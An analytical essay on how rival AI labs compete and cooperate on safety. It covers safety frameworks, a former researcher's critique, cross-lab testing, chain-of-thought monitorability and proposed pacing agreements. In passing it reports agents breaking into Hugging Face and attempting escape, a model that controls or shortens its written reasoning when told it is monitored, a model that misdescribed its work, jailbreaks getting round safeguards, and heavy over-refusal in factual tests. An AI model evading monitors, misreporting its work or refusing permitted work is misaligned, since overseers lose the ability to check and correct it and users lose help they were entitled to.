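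The written promises were a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic paused after deleting its promise to pause, and OpenAI only partly halted work on a model, though its own framework required it to halt. Recent incidents, pressure from staff and the prospect of more bad publicity may have influenced the companies more than either document did.

### The case for a careful lab at the front

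If competition weakens safety promises, a lab that cares about safety might do better not to compete. The usual argument for competing is that such a lab can start a race to the top by setting norms that others follow, attracting careful researchers, and showing that customers will buy from a safe company. A lab far behind the leaders would have less influence, because its rivals could dismiss its precautions as those of a company with nothing dangerous to release.

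The evidence is best for norms. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In another, it credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. These footnotes are good evidence because OpenAI had little to gain by crediting its competitors.

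Anthropic also reports that some companies have introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both built systems that monitor their agents and alert staff to attempts to break out. They may have done so independently, since both had just had the same problem.

Copied practices can also become law. California, New York and the EU now require developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic believes voluntary policies such as its own helped shape these rules. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. Companies covered by such laws must keep a framework even if their rivals lose interest, but the laws may require much less than the best voluntary policy.

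Bad practices can spread in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards in response to careless competitors. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later, though it may have come up with the idea on its own. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports it introduced.

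The evidence that a reputation for caution attracts careful researchers is mostly personal testimony. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed that the people developing very powerful AI should understand its dangers and be willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He and Jacob Coxon have since left with doubts about the AI race, so such a reputation may attract people the company then struggles to keep.

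It is harder to show that safety attracts customers. Huamani of the Associated Press notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company. It has also done very well commercially, but its customers may simply like its coding tools. Zarkesh describes a case in which he thinks a safety policy gave way to competition. Anthropic decided to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a company does not keep customers' data, then reversed the decision. He presumably sees ending it as a safety policy because a lab that keeps records can look for misuse afterwards.

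### Zarkesh's objection

Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic. He published his letter on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He does not accuse his former colleagues of cynicism. His argument is that their good intentions produce a harmful result:

1. People at Anthropic believe that it is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead therefore seems altruistic, and staff can more easily justify compromises on safety that help it stay there.
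3. The justification depends on competitors being worse, so the company has an incentive to go on distrusting them.
4. That distrust makes it harder to agree on anything with rival labs or with China.

He supports the second step with the company's history. At first Anthropic was unsure whether it should work on making AI more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. He writes that by the time he left, the company thought it desirable to advance towards AI that improves itself. He adds that Anthropic's progress has put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and has helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

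*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) makes the claim in Zarkesh's letter sound stronger than it is. The article describes a belief that Anthropic is the only lab that will take the right precautions, while Zarkesh writes that Anthropic doesn't trust others to lead the race. This milder belief is easier to defend and would be enough for his argument.

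A small change to the two-team race model, which is not in the published version, shows how distrust could do damage even between teams that hardly mind who wins. Suppose the follower believes in only a fraction t of the leader's safety. If it stays behind, it now expects (1 − e) × t × s, where e is enmity and s is the leader's safety. The highest safety at which the follower stays behind then becomes L/[1 − (1 − e)t], up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (L) of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2:

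| Share of the leader's safety that the follower believes in (t) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |

Distrust has the same effect here as greater enmity, because the follower sees less reason to let the leader win. The harm comes from exaggerated distrust. If the leader really is only half as safe as it claims, the follower has good reason to try to overtake it.

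A central question is therefore whether Anthropic's distrust is exaggerated, and Zarkesh's evidence on it is limited. Since leaving, he has had hundreds of conversations, many with employees of other labs, and has come to think that competitors share many of Anthropic's concerns. Labs that share these concerns can still act carelessly, as OpenAI did in handling its agents in May and June. But Anthropic's own tests had also led to break-ins, so OpenAI's conduct is only weak evidence that Anthropic should be in the lead.

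He also cannot show what would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google might have moved more slowly with one fewer strong competitor, or they might have raced each other just as hard with no example to copy. He acknowledges much of the good the company has done, including its alignment research and work on regulation, but finds its overall effect hard to justify.

His account of motivated reasoning is more persuasive because he describes it in himself. He found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he did not see how much this had affected his judgement until he left. His conversations since leaving may have biased him in other ways. Still, the letter is first-hand testimony that staff at a lab full of well-meaning people can find its purpose hard to question.

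Zarkesh wants Anthropic to be more willing to trust its competitors. In November, OpenAI published how well its base models predict text, which labs normally guard closely, without any assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh praises this as an "olive branch", though he recognises that OpenAI may favour a slowdown based on this measure because that would suit its competitive position.

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report that Faisal cites. The closest thing to an answer is Anthropic's argument in its February policy that if careful developers hold back alone, the least careful will set the pace. Zarkesh could accept that argument and still object that Anthropic has made it harder for the labs to hold back together.

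## Can rival labs cooperate on safety, and at what cost?

Zarkesh wants rival labs to hold back together, the most ambitious form of cooperation open to them. Labs can also keep competing but warn each other about faults and threats, or agree on minimum standards for every model. The evidence is best for sharing findings, because labs have done that for years.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

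Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed little resistance to requests for help with planning terrorist attacks, designing bioweapons or making drugs. OpenAI found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) worked better on Claude than on OpenAI's models. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept it from making things up but made it much less useful.

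Anthropic also concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own models. A company has little reason to publish a result that favours a competitor unless it believes the result, so this finding is more credible than most comparisons between labs.

The exchange showed that a competitor can find serious faults in models already on sale, though the developers may have known about those faults and released the models anyway. Both labs cautioned that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks with external tools. Unfamiliar software similarly disadvantaged Meta's model in CheatBench.

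### Warning each other

Labs also have a permanent channel for warning each other. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for joint work on safety. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could do great harm. They share it confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how many faults the forum has helped to fix. Unlike INPO in the nuclear industry, the forum doesn't inspect its members.

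Public disclosure has had a more visible effect. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face was embarrassing, but it led Anthropic to search its own records and find break-ins it had overlooked.

The labs' most recent joint warning was about encryption. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They also promised to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that three days before the statement, both had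 joined Google, Apple, Microsoft and others in backing the government's call for everyone to upgrade.

Anthropic and OpenAI rarely issue joint statements because their chief executives are rivals, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). But their statement on cryptography was an easy case for cooperation. The weaknesses were in other people's systems, neither lab hurt its competitive position by reporting them, and the government was coordinating the response. The labs were also defending a shared interest in continuing the research, which the National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to suspend. They argued that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

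### The norm that models should reason in readable text

Labs find it harder to keep norms that limit how they build their own models, such as one concerning models' written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that developers introduced this reasoning in 2024 to make models more capable, and that being able to monitor it was an accidental safety benefit.

In July 2025, 41 researchers from the major American labs and from safety organisations published a joint paper warning that this benefit was fragile. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) quotes their request that developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability", meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought (CoT). The 41 included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI later hired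 and then dismissed Korbak and Balesni, the first two names on the paper.

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides some of its reasoning. Mint's *Caution* calls the technique "recurrent depth". Roughly, the model passes an intermediate result back through its network as numbers, so less of its reasoning has to be written out as text.

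OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor, but not that this technique is the reason. Pachocki called the report "confused" without giving details or denying that the model used extra depth, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has almost 30 pages on monitorability, and the company acknowledges there that it has declined substantially. In one set of more than 13,000 tasks, researchers told models to change how they wrote their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of moderate length:

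| Model | How often it changed its reasoning as told |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A high score is worrying because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could leave out a harmful plan. Astra also sometimes wrote less when researchers told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning.

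OpenAI responds that Astra behaved better than its predecessor in several other alignment tests, and that it is developing monitors that don't rely on written reasoning, including some that examine activity inside the network. It also has evidence that some of the decline in monitorability comes with progress in AI. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers including Pachocki found that better pretraining and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. The researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. This conclusion partly excuses OpenAI, but it is also unwelcome because the company relies heavily on such monitoring. If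 the researchers are right, the norm could slow the loss of readable reasoning but probably couldn't prevent it.

It is debatable whether OpenAI broke the norm. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, says the 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and OpenAI did both. Under the European code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office. But the labs had never agreed on a minimum level of readability, so a developer could follow the recommendation and still release a model that was much harder to monitor.

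In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI had been willing to hold a model back for other faults. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* reports that in late September the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay reliably within its instructions or describe its work accurately enough.

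Pachocki himself has warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored. If hiding some of the reasoning makes a model cheaper or more capable, a lab that keeps all of it readable may fall behind. Mint's columnist thinks OpenAI has already started such a race for commercial advantage, but there is no direct evidence of OpenAI's motive.

### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

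By the summer of 2026, many people inside the labs wanted something stronger than a recommendation. More than 1,100 of them signed the July open letter on "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki signed, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Most of the letter's supporters did not want to stop AI. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a comparison in which pausing means stepping on a car's brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to it.

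Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September brought the same worry to a much larger audience. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. That day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He therefore had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's technology, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

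Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He was therefore describing attitudes inside the company first-hand, but predicting their effect on safety. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he was hopeful about cooperation and wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more achievable.

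His views were common among his colleagues. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Staff at several labs began urging their executives to pause, and two people who attended an OpenAI meeting that week said its chief executive, Sam Altman, was willing to slow down alongside rival labs.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had become good enough at building its successors that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. His second was that, after the Hugging Face attack, he feared a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had already signed the July letter, so Coxon's resignation probably affected when he spoke more than what he believed.

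The plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

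*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the second step might work. For example, if a model could break into computers on its own at a certain rate, its lab would have to pass particular alignment checks before developing it further. Labs could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, supported the call the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon joined them. Altman promised OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the three labs had already been discussing safety for several weeks, though apparently not a general slowdown.

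*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. By then Anthropic had evaluators at work, and the White House had backed similar steps for the whole industry in the Accord on Super Intelligence. So the plan has advanced furthest on steps a lab can take without its competitors' agreement.

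Amodei's proposals combine three kinds of cooperation, with different benefits and dangers. The legal risks below are rough judgements based on Holland & Knight's analysis:

| | Main benefit | Main danger | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | A lab can repair a fault before it causes harm | Attackers or competitors learn something useful | Low |
| Agreeing minimum standards | A careful lab loses less business to a careless one | The rules keep out newcomers or spread a mistaken method | Moderate |
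| Agreeing to slow down | Researchers have more time to find and fix faults | Customers lose the benefits of competition, and labs outside the agreement catch up | High |

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of many joint projects, but automatically condemn an agreement that does nothing except limit output. An agreement between labs to improve their models more slowly could fall into that second category.

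Good intentions may not protect cooperating labs from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck the rule down and refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Labs that want to slow down together would make much the same argument.

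Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on the executives' public statements and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. Asking for a waiver can therefore be used against labs, but acting without one leaves them unprotected. The complaint's claims are unproven, however, and executives can publicly call for a slowdown without having agreed to one.

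The best reply is that most cooperation on safety doesn't limit output. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. That is plausible if the labs exchange safety information but set their own timetables. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data.

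Labs would face less antitrust risk if a government ordered a real slowdown than if they agreed to one themselves. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes a system in which a developer pauses some of its work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers also pause while they investigate. It names antitrust law as a major obstacle. A regulator could run such a system without an agreement between the companies.

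### Would it create a cartel?

Critics also object that a slowdown would benefit the companies proposing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden start-ups and developers of open models more than established labs. A slowdown would also let the leading labs spend less on training without fearing that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies also have doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

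The American Conservative compares safety cooperation between labs to railway cartels, which lobbied for published prices so that no member could secretly undercut the rest. This is a serious point, because the outside evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggest for firms in a dangerous race could work just as well for firms colluding to save money.

The evaluators' independence is also disputed. The American Conservative alleges that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but expects evaluators who work inside Anthropic on much lower salaries to eventually apply for jobs there.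 Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines.

A size threshold is the best answer to the charge that safety rules burden newcomers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. But a company trying to catch up with the leaders would probably have to spend that much, so the rules would begin to apply just as it became a serious competitor.

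Amodei also wants a law that would cover every American frontier lab, which partly answers Karpf's objection. His motive matters less if officials choose the evaluators and set the limits, and companies can still compete on price. An agreement could make the leading labs richer and still reduce the risk of a disaster. The opposite is also possible, so the details of any limit matter more than the sincerity of the person proposing it.

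### Can labs that distrust each other keep an agreement?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to risk, so the distrust between the two companies predates most of their products. Coxon's remark about paranoia and Zarkesh's letter both suggest that this distrust still influences decisions.

Rivals don't have to trust each other if they can check what the others are doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Altman's offer to slow down alongside other labs, rather than alone, fits that pattern. Checking is easiest for what leaves clear records, such as the size of a training run. It would be harder to verify that a competitor had not found a way to get more from the same computing power.

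### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump opposed the call for a slowdown, and ABC News reports that the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

Whether he is right depends on how fast Chinese labs are progressing. Suppose that American labs are 10 points ahead on a capability scale and gain 12 points a year, while Chinese labs gain 8. If the American labs slowed to 9, their lead would still grow. If they slowed to 6, it would disappear in five years. These numbers are invented, and the example holds the Chinese rate constant. If American labs slowed, Chinese labs might slow too, because some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models.

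Chinese officials have reasons for suspicion, although this is inferred from what Anthropic has published, not from anything the officials have said. Anthropic argues in a paper about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. An official in Beijing could easily see that as a request to accept second place. The Decoder found "Cold War logic" in an essay Amodei published in June.

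Amodei's best argument also comes from the Cold War, when enemies agreed to limit their missiles while each kept enough to deter the other. He thinks the easiest agreement would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Countries would find it harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to limit AI that improves itself. So far the United States and China have taken a smaller step. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

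### What if every lab adopts the same mistake?

Even an agreement that everyone kept could do harm if it spread a bad method. Suppose five labs each choose their own way of making models safe, and each method has an independent 20% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one lab has a flawed method is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but the chance that all five do is only 0.03%. If they all adopt one of these methods, both chances become 20%.

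It is better for labs to use the same safety method if a single unsafe lab is enough to cause a catastrophe, but different methods are better if the labs with sound ones could recognise the danger and contain it. An agreement can make things worse in both cases if labs choose the shared method because it is cheap or easy to measure, and it is much less reliable than the methods they gave up.

The danger differs among the three kinds of cooperation. Sharing findings usually makes it easier to discover a mistake that labs have in common, since someone at another lab may see what the first team missed. A minimum standard can make such a mistake harder to find, because a lab that has passed the required test has less reason to look further. For example, if a standard relied entirely on reading models' reasoning, and models learned to reason without writing it down, every lab could lose its main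 safeguard at about the same time. A slowdown would give researchers time to notice the mistake, but only if some of them were free to work on alternatives.

Labs could reduce this danger by agreeing on what a model must not do and letting each developer choose its own training method. They could also use several evaluators with different tests. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic worked roughly this way, because each company brought tests the other had not designed.
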